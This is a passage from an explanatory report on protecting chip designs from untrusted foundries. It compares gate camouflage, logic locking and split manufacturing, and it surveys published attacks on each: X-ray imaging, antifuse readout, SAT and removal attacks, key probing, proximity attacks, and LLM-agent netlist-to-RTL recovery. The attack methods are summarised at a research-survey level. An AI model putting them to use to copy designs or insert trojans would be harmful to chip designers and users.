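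An earlier remedy set the thresholds after manufacture by stressing the transistors electrically. This took about 20 seconds the first time and up to an hour the second, and could not be repeated a third time. Kim and colleagues instead give every gate identical transistors and an eight-bit code that makes it an AND, an OR, an XOR, a buffer or the inverse of any of these. Sending 96 bits of code over a one-megabit-per-second link takes 96 microseconds, and the owner can change the code as often as necessary.

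The paper says that this "inherently eliminates information leakage risks from untrusted foundries", but its own comparison table rates the leakage as "low". The central point is correct for a foundry that has only the layout, because the layout doesn't contain the codes. But the layout still shows how many gates there are, how they connect and where the codes enter. An eight-bit code also hides at most four bits of information about what its gate does, because only 16 different functions of two inputs exist.

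The threat model also leaves out the period after the chip goes on sale, so it doesn't support the word "eliminates". A foundry could then buy a working chip, and the paper doesn't test whether someone with such a chip could deduce the codes. It doesn't explain where the chip would store the codes when the power is off, either. The scheme is in effect a form of logic locking, like a crosstalk chip with secret control values, and has to withstand the same attacks.

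Kim and colleagues tested one attack in simulation, differential power analysis, which Macha had also considered for crosstalk gates. The attack recovered parts of the key from an ordinary circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, after 8,000 to 9,000 power measurements. It recovered one of the 16 key bytes from the camouflaged circuit after 100,000. This is a good result against a buyer, but it is irrelevant to what a foundry can learn from a layout. AES is also a strange choice for testing secrecy, because its design is public, though it makes more sense for testing whether ordinary design software can handle the gates.

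In a 28-nanometre process, the camouflaged AES circuit took up almost 12 times the area of the ordinary one and needed nearly four times as long to encrypt a block. It used 65 times the power, partly because it ran at a higher clock speed. A designer might accept these increases for a small circuit that protects something valuable, but hardly for the thousands of arithmetic units in an AI processor.

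### X-ray pictures of intact wiring

How well camouflage works against a buyer depends partly on the buyer's instruments. Since 2010, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland have been developing X-ray microscopes that can image a chip's layers without removing them. They use a method called ptychography, in which the beam scans overlapping spots on the sample, a detector records how the X-rays scatter, and software calculates the image that a lens would otherwise form.

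By 2017 the group could resolve details of 15 nanometres, but only in a small pillar cut out of the chip. Two years later it imaged part of a whole 16-nanometre chip after only thinning the silicon underneath, as Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes. ("16-nanometre" is a label for the generation of the process, and most of the wires are wider.) Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, extracted the pattern of part of one metal layer from the images and found that its connections matched the design file.

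The resolution record fell again in 2024, when the group imaged a piece less than 5 micrometres wide from a commercial chip at 4 nanometres (Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*). Individual transistors are visible at that resolution.

| Year | Chip | Region | Resolution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, overview | 16 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | 30 hours |
| 2019, detail | 16 nm | 40 µm across | 18.9 nm | 60 hours |
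| 2024 | 7 nm | Under 5 µm across | 4 nm | 40 hours |
| 2026, laboratory instrument | 130 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | 75–80 nm | Just over 10 hours |

These regions are tiny. At the rate of the detailed 2019 scan, imaging one square millimetre would take more than five years, and imaging a large AI processor of 800 square millimetres would take over 4,000 years. Holler and colleagues expected better X-ray sources and optics to increase the useful X-ray flux ten-thousandfold, enough to image a square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution in under 30 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade of the Swiss X-ray source could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. But in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues still considered high-resolution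 X-ray imaging too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

An attacker may not need to image the whole chip, though. The circuitry that checks a password or stores a key can occupy a very small area, and the Swiss instrument can zoom in on a chosen region after a coarse scan.

The Swiss scans need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Only a limited number exist, and outside users must apply for time on them. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) instead used a modified electron microscope at NIST. A new detector cut the time needed to image one small region from about 240 hours to just over ten, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough for similar quality. The chip was from an old generation, with wires 160 nanometres wide, and they had to thin it on both sides.

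Better software can also compensate for imperfect measurements. In *BeST*, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (November 2026) reconstructed the structure of a commercial microchip from X-ray data with errors in the recorded beam positions. Their method fits one three-dimensional model to all the measurements together. The usual method, which reconstructs each view separately and then combines them, gave no usable result from the same data.

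This kind of picture is particularly relevant to crosstalk gates, because couplings depend on the sizes and spacing of wires in three dimensions. Thresholds are harder to see, since they depend on traces of other elements in the silicon. Holler and colleagues say that their microscope can detect such traces through X-ray fluorescence, the characteristic X-rays that each element gives off, and that this could help identify transistor types.

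### Reading the antifuses of the RP2350

If a gate's function depends on a value loaded after manufacture, that value has to be stored somewhere. Many chips use antifuses, memory cells that can be written once by permanently breaking down a thin layer of insulation. Vendors have marketed them as "high security" memory that is much harder to read from outside than other types.

The computer company Raspberry Pi tested the security of its RP2350 microcontroller (a small processor for embedded devices) with a public hacking contest. It doubled the prize to $20,000 after nobody had won by the first deadline. It then received four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* contrasts this openness with other vendors' "security through obscurity".

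The security company IOActive read the antifuse bits directly using passive voltage contrast, the same technique that had exposed threshold-based camouflage. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) described the attack in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* and called the vendors' security claims "untrue". According to IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), an attacker with a chip and the right laboratory equipment could extract the antifuse contents in days.

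The simple form of the attack recovers only the OR of two neighbouring rows of memory, not each row separately (IOActive, 2025). A 0 means that both bits are 0, but a 1 leaves three possible pairs of bits. The finding still matters beyond one microcontroller, because the memory is an off-the-shelf block from the design-software company Synopsys.

A foundry that couldn't find a code in the layout could likewise buy a finished chip and try to read the code from its memory, and it would know exactly where on the chip to look. If every chip had a different code, though, the foundry would learn only the code of the chip it had destroyed. A scheme like that of Kim and colleagues doesn't have this protection by default, because the gates must perform the same functions in every copy of a design.

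### AI agents and the cost of labour

Part of the case for obscurity is that few people have the skill and patience to work through a netlist. The tools that Sisejkovic and colleagues described in 2023 only partly automated the job. According to the survey *SoK*, growing transistor counts have made it impractical to analyse the images by hand, and research has moved towards machine learning. Large language models have since begun to do some of the interpretation that follows the image analysis.

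*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes LOCA, a system that turns an anonymous netlist back into register-transfer-level code, the readable form in which engineers write designs. The paper lists the foundry among the parties that might hold such a netlist. LOCA divides the circuit into pieces, which several AI agents rewrite in parallel. For each piece, a formal verification tool then either proves that the rewrite does exactly what the original did or gives the agents a counterexample.

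A straight copy of the netlist would pass the proof, so the researchers also required the recovered code to be compact. On five new designs, LOCA had higher overall recovery rates than the alternatives with all three language models the researchers tried. Five designs are a small sample. The experiments also used complete netlists, so they don't show how well the agents would handle camouflaged gates, whose functions would be missing from the netlist.

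In the same month, other researchers released *RTLREX* (2026), another system for recovering high-level code, and two tests for AI agents. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents understand unfamiliar hardware, and *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests how well they can rebuild a circuit from experiments on its pins. Fan and colleagues had already reported that their camouflage withstood tests with AI-based reverse engineering, but research on attacks has advanced since then.

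Easier interpretation probably helps the foundry more than the buyer. A buyer still has to take the chip apart and produce a nearly perfect netlist before such an agent can start, while a foundry can extract one from the layout file. Somebody would first have to adapt the extraction software to unfamiliar gates, such as crosstalk gates, but AI agents can now do much of that programming too. The recovered code could also help a foundry insert a targeted trojan, because it shows where to find the counters and state machines (the circuits that keep track of what a chip is doing) that an attacker needs to locate.

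## Logic locking: a function set by a secret key after manufacture

Secret control values for crosstalk gates and the loadable function codes of Kim and colleagues are both forms of logic locking. The designer adds key-controlled elements to a circuit, sends the locked design to the foundry, and loads the secret key into the finished chips. Without the right key, a chip gives wrong outputs. Researchers have published such schemes and attacks on them since 2008, so there is far more evidence about locking than about crosstalk logic.

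### Key gates, key memory and activation

The most common key gate is an XOR gate placed on one of the circuit's existing wires. Its inputs are the wire's signal and one bit of the key. If the key bit is 0, the signal passes unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate inverts the signal. An XNOR gate does the reverse. *RTL Interconnect Obfuscation By Polymorphic Switch Boxes For Secure Hardware Generation* (Chakraborty and Vemuri, 2024) gives the example of a circuit with one key gate of each type, which works only when the two key bits are 0 and 1.

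The type of gate should not reveal its key bit. *Logic Locking* (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019) describes a careless scheme that puts AND and OR gates on random wires. An AND gate lets the signal through only when its key bit is 1, and an OR gate only when it is 0, so anyone who can see the gate knows the bit. With XOR gates, the designer can add inverters and let synthesis software merge the gates and inverters into the surrounding logic, so that either key value looks plausible.

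Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues (2019) recommend storing the key in tamper-proof memory on the chip, with sensors that trigger erasure during an attack, in *Keynote*, a survey of the field's first decade. A key of a few hundred bits is enough.

Most schemes use the same key for every copy of a design, so one leaked key would unlock them all. EPIC, the first published scheme, addresses this by having each chip create its own pair of cryptographic keys when it first powers up. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the common key for that one chip. The chip can then be activated anywhere without revealing the common key, and the designer controls how many chips work.

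*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) compared five defences against design theft. Only locking was supposed to work against all four untrusted parties: the company that integrates the design, the foundry, the test facility and the buyer.

### A crosstalk gate as a one-bit lock

The Missouri group's AND/OR gate becomes a locked gate with a one-bit key if the owner sets its control value after manufacture and keeps that value secret. The gate avoids the flaw in the careless scheme because both settings produce a useful function.

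The evidence on locking applies to this gate despite its unusual physics. Rangarajan, Patnaik and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the Doors to Dynamic Camouflaging*, point out that any locking problem can be rewritten as a camouflage problem and vice versa. They model a gate with eight possible functions as eight ordinary gates and a selector controlled by a three-bit key. An attacker therefore needs only the list of a gate's possible functions, which a foundry could get for a crosstalk gate by parasitic extraction.

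Suppose the foundry buys a working chip. It can use the chip as an oracle, feeding it inputs and observing the correct outputs. The input (0,0) gives 0 whether the gate is an AND or an OR, and (1,1) gives 1 either way, so neither reveals the key. A single query with the input (1,0) does reveal it, because an AND gives 0 and an OR gives 1.

Inside a larger circuit, the attacker has to choose inputs that make a gate's effect visible at the output. Suppose one locked gate combines A and B, and another combines the result with C. Each gate could be an AND or an OR, which makes four possible keys. The real chip has an OR followed by an AND.

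| Input (A, B, C) | AND, AND | AND, OR | OR, AND | OR, OR | Real chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first query rules out both keys that make the last gate an OR. The second query separates the remaining two.

### The SAT attack

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) automated this reasoning in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*. Their attack uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Such problems can be very hard, but according to Guin and Subramanyan, modern solvers regularly handle practical ones with millions of variables.

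If $C(X,K)$ is the locked circuit's output for input $X$ and key $K$, the solver first looks for an input and two keys such that

$$C(X,K_1) \neq C(X,K_2)$$

If two keys give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. The attacker gives that input to the working chip and adds the correct output to the formula, which rules out every key that gives a different output, often many at once. The solver then looks for another input on which two of the remaining keys give different outputs. When no such input exists, all the remaining keys produce the same output for every input, so the attacker can use any of them.

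This stopping rule is the main advantage over trying random inputs, which might never include the one that separates two remaining keys. It also handles redundant settings, so for Macha's chain of three crosstalk gates, the attack would end with two keys that both work.

Subramanyan and colleagues tested six locking schemes on 441 circuits and recovered working keys for 418 of them, or 95 percent. According to Tan and colleagues, they made the locked circuits from 23 standard benchmark circuits and set a limit of ten hours. El Massad and others independently used a similar attack on camouflaged chips in the same year. *Security analysis of Anti-SAT*, by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, summarises Subramanyan's result as breaking every existing technique "within few hours".

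A longer key helps less than the growth in possible keys suggests. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, found that the number of rounds in the attack grows linearly with key length. Doubling the key length squares the number of possible keys but only roughly doubles the number of queries.

The whole field relies on weak benchmarks. The most popular collection has circuits of about 6 to 3,000 gates, and Tan and colleagues doubt that these represent designs anyone would pay to protect. They also found that time limits in published tests ranged from seconds to days. So it is hard to say how long the attack would take on a locked block of an AI processor. But the defenders mostly tested their schemes on the same small circuits, so this uncertainty isn't evidence in their favour.

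### Locks that resist the solver but barely lock

A small circuit, c2670, best resisted the 2015 attack. Guin and Subramanyan explain that it contains a large tree of AND gates, whose output changes for only one combination of inputs. Each query therefore rules out very few keys.

Designers began adding such structures on purpose. In SARLock, published in 2016, each wrong key causes an error for exactly one input pattern (Knechtel and Patnaik, 2019), so in the worst case each query eliminates only one key. At a billion queries a second, an attack on a 64-bit key could take more than 580 years.

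But a chip locked this way works almost perfectly even with a wrong key. A pirated chip with a wrong 64-bit key, fed a billion random inputs a second, would make an error about once in 580 years, so a dishonest foundry could sell it. Designers added ordinary key gates to make errors more frequent, but the AppSAT and Double DIP attacks of 2017 find the key bits for those gates, leaving only the part of the lock that rarely causes errors.

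Overhead was part of the reason. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Paradigm Shift*, Šišejković, Merchant and colleagues (2019) criticised the field for concentrating on low-overhead countermeasures that had little effect on the output, and reported that more than 99 percent corruption was possible if the circuit took up more area.

Locking also has a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*, Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) proved that for large classes of circuits, no lock can make it exponentially hard for someone with a working chip to obtain even an approximate copy. They also showed that a lock can prevent exact recovery with reasonable overhead. How much this helps depends on the circuit. An approximate copy may be useless if the circuit has to decode every instruction correctly, but good enough if it processes images.

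Large AND trees are also easy to spot, because their outputs almost never change. An attacker with the netlist can look for such signals and remove the block that produces them. The exchange continued through several more rounds:

| Defence | Idea | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| XOR and XNOR key gates, 2008 | Wrong key bits invert signals | SAT attack, 2015 |
| SARLock and Anti-SAT, 2016 | Each query rules out few keys | Removal of the added block, 2016; approximate keys, 2017 |
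| Loops in the wiring, 2017 | The basic SAT attack cannot handle loops | CycSAT, 2017 |
| Stripped-functionality locking, 2017 | Removing the lock leaves a faulty circuit | FALL, 2019 |

### Attacks without a working chip

A foundry making a new design has no oracle yet, so attacks that need only the netlist are especially relevant. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and Garg, 2017) describes one. Synthesis software optimizes a circuit in characteristic ways that depend on its intended function. The attack resynthesizes the circuit with different keys and selects the key whose result most resembles the netlist. It succeeded on eight large benchmark circuits with two locking schemes.

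Chakraborty and colleagues put its accuracy at about 65 percent of the key bits, a modest gain over the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A machine-learning attack called SAIL reached up to 94 percent when synthesis had made only slight changes around the key gates, but only about 49 percent when the changes went deeper.

Test data can leak the key too. Designers give testers input patterns chosen to reveal as many manufacturing faults as possible, and the choice depends on the circuit's true function. Rangarajan and colleagues give an example with two hidden gates, each an AND or an OR. The patterns detect 100 percent of possible faults if an attacker guesses both gates correctly, and between 38 and 78 percent under the other three guesses. The designer can avoid this leak by having the chips tested with a decoy function and setting the real one afterwards.

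The structural problem has persisted. Zhou, Rezaei and Shen (2019) argued that every scheme invented since the SAT attack was open to structural analysis unless the designer provably disguised the locked circuit, which nobody knew how to do. CySER (2026), slides from an April seminar, lists papers from 2019 to 2025 on attacks that work without an oracle.

### The Abu Dhabi chip and its open invitation

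In October 2017 a group at New York University Abu Dhabi announced a locked chip containing an ARM microprocessor, which GlobalFoundries had made in Singapore on a 65-nanometre process. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) invited attackers to try to break the chip and offered them all the information about it except the key. It also said that the chips "can't be reverse engineered" and that the method could protect any digital chip.

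The group had locked some of the processor's control units with stripped-functionality logic locking, or SFLL. The designer changes the circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for certain protected inputs, and a separate restore unit corrects those outputs when it has the right key. This was meant to defeat the removal attacks, because an attacker who finds and removes the restore unit is left with a faulty circuit.

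SFLL's inventors had presented it as provably secure. *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) reports that the FALL attack of 2019 recovered keys in about 90 percent of cases. The attack analyses what the circuit's parts compute and doesn't need an oracle. Tan and colleagues record that the attack's tests covered 20 benchmark circuits with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Sinanoglu, one of SFLL's inventors, unlocked a version of SFLL within minutes in another 2019 paper, written with Yang and Tang.

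These results broke versions of the scheme without recovering the key of the 2017 chip, but anyone choosing a lock today would care more about the scheme. Sinanoglu and others developed further variants. In 2019 the field held its first shared contest, with about 40 participants. Tan and colleagues, who ran it, explain that researchers had until then mostly attacked their own reconstructions of each other's locks.

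### Secret connections

A designer can also lock the wiring. *Cross-Lock* (Shamsi, Li and colleagues, 2018) sends groups of wires through a crossbar, a grid in which any incoming wire can connect to any outgoing one. Each crossing has a programmable via, an antifuse between two metal layers that conducts only if the owner programs it. The foundry makes the whole grid but doesn't know which crossings will conduct. Unlike the couplings in a crosstalk chip, these connections can't be read from the layout file.

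The grid is also compact, because vias in the same row or column share programming transistors. A grid of 20 by 20 wires has 400 vias but needs only 40 programming transistors.

Cross-Lock resists the SAT attack by making useful queries hard for the solver to find, because so many paths through the circuit are possible. Unlike with SARLock, the attacker may need only a few queries. On small benchmark circuits, the attack took orders of magnitude longer than against XOR key gates with the same key length. Shamsi and colleagues compare this to attacks on ciphers, which can go from easy to intractable when the designer adds a few more rounds of scrambling. This is encouraging, but the protection could weaken as solvers improve.

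Chakraborty and Vemuri lock connections with smaller switch boxes. Each box takes in two wires and either passes them straight through or swaps them. An ordinary box has four transistors and four key bits, for 16 combinations. Their version uses four polymorphic transistors, which can behave as either of the two standard transistor types. Each transistor needs two key bits, so the box has eight key bits and 256 combinations.

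The larger number overstates the benefit. Each polymorphic transistor has four settings, but two of them turn it on and two turn it off. So 16 of the 256 combinations pass the wires straight through, compared with one of 16 in the ordinary box. A random guess has a 1-in-16 chance of being right in both cases. An attacker who assumes the box either passes or swaps the wires has only two possibilities to try.

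### Functions that change while the chip runs

Rangarajan and colleagues study a magnetic device that can compute eight functions. A control input switches it between AND and OR, as in a crosstalk gate, and it can also compute six other functions. The researchers call their approach dynamic camouflaging because the owner sets the functions after manufacture and can change them while the chip runs.

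Their analysis of the foundry assumes that no working chip is on sale yet. They hid half the gates of a benchmark circuit, 7,228 in all, and supposed that an attacker had identified 90 percent of them correctly. The remaining errors still made 43 percent of the output bits wrong, close to the 50 percent of a random circuit. With only 32 hidden gates in a smaller circuit, the same success rate left about 2 percent of the output bits wrong, so hiding a few gates achieves little, as with ordinary camouflage.

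Once the chip is on sale, anyone who buys one can use it as an oracle, feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Rangarajan and colleagues respond by having gates switch functions during use, so that the same input does not always give the same output and the attacker's equations contradict each other. To keep the chip working, they limit the changes to versions of the circuit that compute the same thing, exactly or approximately. They recommend the method for work that tolerates errors, such as image processing and machine learning. It would be much less suitable for control logic.

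These results come from simulations of magnetic devices with an estimated switching time of 258 trillionths of a second. They support the general idea of choosing functions after manufacture, but not crosstalk gates in particular.

### Probing the key and editing the masks

Most of this research assumes that an attacker cannot open the working chip. Engels and colleagues object that a foundry can. They first published the argument in 2019 as *The End of Logic Locking?*, and the final version lists what a foundry has: an error-free netlist, the masks, locked and unlocked chips, and a laboratory for finding the causes of manufacturing failures.

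A locked circuit stops working without its key, so the key has to stay in ordinary registers for as long as the chip runs. An encryption key is less exposed because a chip can fetch it from protected memory, use it briefly and clear it. Tamper-proof memory protects the stored copy of the locking key but not the copy in the registers. The key's values also stay constant, which makes them much easier to measure than a fast-changing signal. If every chip uses the same key, measuring it in one chip reveals it for all of them.

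A scheme such as EPIC, which activates each chip separately, limits the damage. The foundry would learn the common key and could reconstruct the design, but it couldn't activate extra chips with that key alone. Engels and colleagues answer that the foundry could also make a small change to the masks. Individual activation relies on a random value that differs between chips. If an altered mask made that value constant, one activation would work for every later copy. Mask makers already have the equipment for such changes because they routinely repair small defects, and a repair costs much less than a new set of masks. The foundry might even disguise the altered gate with camouflage, a technique designers use to protect their own chips.

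Logic locking is a defence against copying, and the foundry can undermine it by altering the chip. Locking could make a targeted trojan harder to place, because the key gates obscure which signals rarely change, but it can't verify that the foundry built the circuit as designed.

Engels and colleagues made a theoretical argument without attacking a chip. Other researchers have since demonstrated part of it by using optical probing to extract the keys of a locked circuit on a 28-nanometre programmable chip. Even the Cross-Lock paper says in a footnote that secure locking is probably impossible at a reasonable cost if an attacker can read voltages on a large scale.

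Defenders of locking usually reply that other protections should handle probing. Chakraborty and colleagues note that an attacker who can probe a chip threatens every secret in it, not just the locking key, and that shields and sensors exist to prevent probing. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) leaves probing out of its attack model because shields can counter it. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) cites several designs for shields and probing detectors.

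That reply is fair when the attacker is a buyer, but weaker against the foundry, which would build the shields and has their layout. Engels and colleagues think such measures make attacks harder without removing the underlying problem.

They accept that locking could stop a lone rogue employee, or somebody who intercepts the layout file but never gets hold of a chip. They also acknowledge that a major foundry has a reputation to lose, though many smaller ones exist. Locking works best for chips that never reach the open market. An AI company that kept all its processors in its own data centres might benefit, provided it activated them itself and no working chip went back to the foundry.

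A more recent proposal, *K-Gate Lock* (2025), uses several keys because the standard attacks assume a single static key. This might also complicate probing, but the paper presents it as a defence against attackers who query a working chip.

### What would count as a secure lock

The cycle of locks and attacks was long partly because researchers seldom agreed on what a lock had to achieve. In 2017, El Massad and colleagues offered an early formal definition and a scheme, Meerkat, designed to reveal nothing about the key or the intended function.

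*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) examined several definitions and found serious flaws in most of them. The one behind SFLL required that no attacker could recover any circuit except with a tiny probability. No lock can satisfy that, because an attacker who always answers with the same circuit will be right whenever the locked circuit is that one.

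They propose a stricter but achievable test. The designer takes two circuits and locks one at random, and the attacker has to work out which. The designer must state in advance what the lock reveals, such as the circuit's size, and the two circuits must match in whatever is revealed. The test suits a foundry that has only the layout, since an attacker with a working chip could often tell the circuits apart by querying it.

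A universal circuit, which can be programmed to imitate any circuit up to a given size, passes the test. The key is its program. The foundry learns only the size, because everything specific to the design is in the key, which is loaded after manufacture. But a universal circuit is much larger than the circuit it imitates. Beerel and colleagues proved that any substantially smaller lock that passes the test would have to rely on cryptographic assumptions, meaning that certain problems are believed to be hard to solve. None of the schemes they surveyed relied on such assumptions, which suggests that none would pass.

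Researchers have also become better at measuring how much of a key remains secret. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) counts exactly how many keys are consistent with a set of queries. If $N$ keys survive, the remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits, so a lock with a 64-bit key and about a million surviving keys has only about 20 bits of uncertainty. Thornton applied the method to 70 locked circuits from TrustHub, a public benchmark collection, and in every one the remaining uncertainty was lower than the advertised key length.

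## Split manufacturing: dividing the wiring between two makers

Split manufacturing withholds part of the layout file from the foundry, rather than a key as in logic locking. The untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a trusted company adds the remaining wiring, so the foundry sees the gates but not all of the connections between them.

### IARPA's programme and its test chips

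Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the idea to the US defence research agency DARPA in about 2006, according to Perez and Pagliarini (2020) in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, took it up in 2011. Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a set of slides for potential bidders, said the aim was to let American agencies use the best commercial foundries, many of them abroad, while being almost certain that nobody had copied or tampered with the design. The foreign foundry would stop after the first or second metal layer, and a secure plant in the United States would finish the chip. The programme would start with 130-nanometre chips and reach 22 nanometres within about four years. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips* lists Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, Northrop Grumman and a division of Raytheon among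 the main contractors.

The plan relies on an older plant being able to make the wider upper wires. But Polla pointed out that the first wiring layers need the same manufacturing capability as the transistors. Splitting the chip at these low layers hides the most from the untrusted foundry, but it requires a trusted plant that is nearly as advanced, and a designer with access to such a plant has less need of the other foundry. Splitting higher up is cheaper but reveals more of the wiring.

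The two companies' layers also have to fit together. Where the trusted company's first via lands on the foundry's last wire, a basic rule is

$$W_{\text{wire}} \geq W_{\text{via}} + 2E$$

where $W_{\text{wire}}$ is the foundry's minimum wire width, $W_{\text{via}}$ is the width of the trusted company's via, and $E$ is the margin of metal that the via needs on each side. A via 100 nanometres wide with a 20-nanometre margin needs a wire at least 140 nanometres wide. Modern processes have more complicated rules than this. Ready-made blocks cause trouble as well. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so a split below that cuts through them and somebody has to redesign them. If an outside vendor supplied the block, the designer may not even have its full layout.

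Several teams made working chips this way. One group used GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted foundry and IBM's plant in Burlington as the trusted one, at 130 nanometres. Its small memory used 75 percent of the area and 88 percent of the power of a conventional version at the same clock speed. Perez and Pagliarini explain that those savings came from a better design method that the conventional version didn't use. Another group made a 65-nanometre programmable chip. Across the demonstrations, the reported performance loss was about 5 percent and almost no chips were faulty. By 2016 GlobalFoundries owned the Burlington plant too, so a designer who relies on two separate companies may have to watch for mergers.

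### Clues left by the layout software

The number of possible connections makes the foundry's task of working out the missing wiring look hopeless. If the wires between ten gate outputs and ten gate inputs are missing, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to pair the outputs with the inputs. With 500 of each, the number of pairings has more than 1,100 digits.

But the designer's software puts connected gates close together, because short wires save power, time and space. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, measured this in five industrial circuits with hundreds of thousands of connections. Half of all connected gates were within about three micrometres of each other. An attacker can therefore guess the missing wiring by joining each loose end to its nearest plausible partner, which researchers call a proximity attack.

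Other clues narrow the choice. A gate can drive only a limited electrical load, so it can't connect to too many inputs or to very distant ones. A connection is probably wrong if it would make the chip too slow for its clock or create a loop in logic that shouldn't have any. The foundry also sees short stubs of wire where the missing connections begin, and these tend to point towards their destinations.

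The clues are much weaker when thousands of candidates are nearby. Patnaik and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 500 missing connections. Even if an attacker narrows each connection to an average of 1.4 candidates, always including the right one, up to about 10⁷³ complete circuits remain.

### Attacks on small and large circuits

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri published the first proximity attack in 2013. It worked on designs made of separate blocks with few connections between them. On standard test circuits with up to about 3,500 gates, it recovered an average of 96 percent of the missing connections.

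Many modern designs are flattened, meaning that the software lays out the whole circuit at once instead of block by block. Wang and others therefore built an attack that chooses all the connections together. It treats them as a network-flow problem, like finding the cheapest way to send goods from many factories to many shops, with distance in place of shipping cost and the limit on each gate's load as its capacity. On a flattened circuit called c7552, the attack recovered 93 percent of the connections, compared with 42 percent for the 2013 method. On b18, which has about 94,000 gates, it recovered 17 percent and the older method less than 1 percent.

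Machine learning made such attacks faster and somewhat more accurate. In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on nine complete designs to learn how the visible layers relate to the hidden ones. For each loose input, the network compares up to 31 candidate outputs and picks the most likely one, using distances, electrical limits and images of the nearby wiring.

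With a split after the first metal layer, the neural network recovered 11 percent of the connections on average, against 9 percent for the network-flow attack. With a split after the third layer, they recovered 66 and 59 percent. These averages exclude the largest circuits, on which the network-flow attack ran for more than a day without finishing. The neural network took about 48 minutes on b18 with the split after the first layer and under eight minutes with the split after the third.

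| Attack | Circuit and size | Split after metal layer | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and others, 2013 | c7552, 3,513 gates | Not stated | 94% |
| Wang and others, network flow | c7552 | Not stated | 93% |
| Same attack, rerun by Li and colleagues | c7552 | 1 | 12% |
| Same attack, rerun by Li and colleagues | c7552 | 3 | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, neural network | c7552 | 1 | 11% |
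| Li and colleagues, neural network | c7552 | 3 | 72% |
| Li and colleagues, neural network | b18, about 94,000 gates | 1 | 5% |
| Li and colleagues, neural network | b18 | 3 | 24% |
| Zhang and others, machine learning, 2018 | superblue1, 847,000 gates | 4 | 3% |

The results for c7552 range from 11 to 94 percent, but the studies are hard to compare because they used different layouts and split layers, and some didn't report the layer. A higher split helps the attacker because it leaves fewer connections to guess and more wiring to guess from. In the layouts of Li and colleagues, c7552 had about 2,000 loose input fragments when split after the first layer and about 300 when split after the third.

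Circuit size seems to matter most. On b18, the neural network got about three-quarters of the connections wrong even with the higher split. The 2018 attack on superblue1 included the right answer in its list of candidates about 75 percent of the time, but Li and colleagues say such lists could have hundreds or thousands of entries. An AI processor is far larger than either circuit.

It would be risky to rely on these low figures, though. The neural network learned from only nine designs and ran on a single graphics card. A large foundry has layouts from many customers and could train a much bigger model, which would probably do better. AI chips are also unusually repetitive, and an accelerator can contain thousands of copies of the same arithmetic unit. Perez and Pagliarini suggest that an attacker who correctly recovers one copy of a repeated block might find all the others with a quick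 look at the structure. An accelerator's memories are easy to recognise too, because their regular pattern is visible in the transistors alone.

### Recovered wires and recovered function

The share of connections recovered doesn't show whether the resulting circuit works. Patnaik and colleagues also simulated the circuits that the network-flow attack produced, feeding each a million test inputs.

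| Circuit | Connections recovered | Tests with at least one wrong output bit | Share of output bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| c880 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| c7552 | 97.8% | 69.5% | 1.6% |
| c2670 | 86.3% | 99.9% | 7% |

An attacker who had almost 98 percent of c7552's connections would have a circuit that made a mistake on most inputs, although few of its output bits would be wrong. The attacker would have to find and fix the remaining errors before selling copies, but might already have enough to understand the design or find a good place for a trojan.

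A circuit can also work correctly when some of its connections differ from the original. Chen and Vemuri adapted the SAT attack, described earlier for locked chips, by treating each missing connection as a selector with a secret setting. With a working chip to query, they recovered a circuit with the right function for every benchmark they tried, including b18. The connections were identical to the original in seven cases and different in the rest.

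This result depends on the attacker having a finished chip. Split manufacturing normally assumes that the foundry doesn't have one, which is reasonable during the first production run or for military chips that never go on sale. A foundry that can buy the product could image the upper wiring instead of guessing it. That wiring is the coarsest on the chip and the first that an analyst reaches, and the foundry already has the layout of the lower layers.

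### Moving gates and lifting wires

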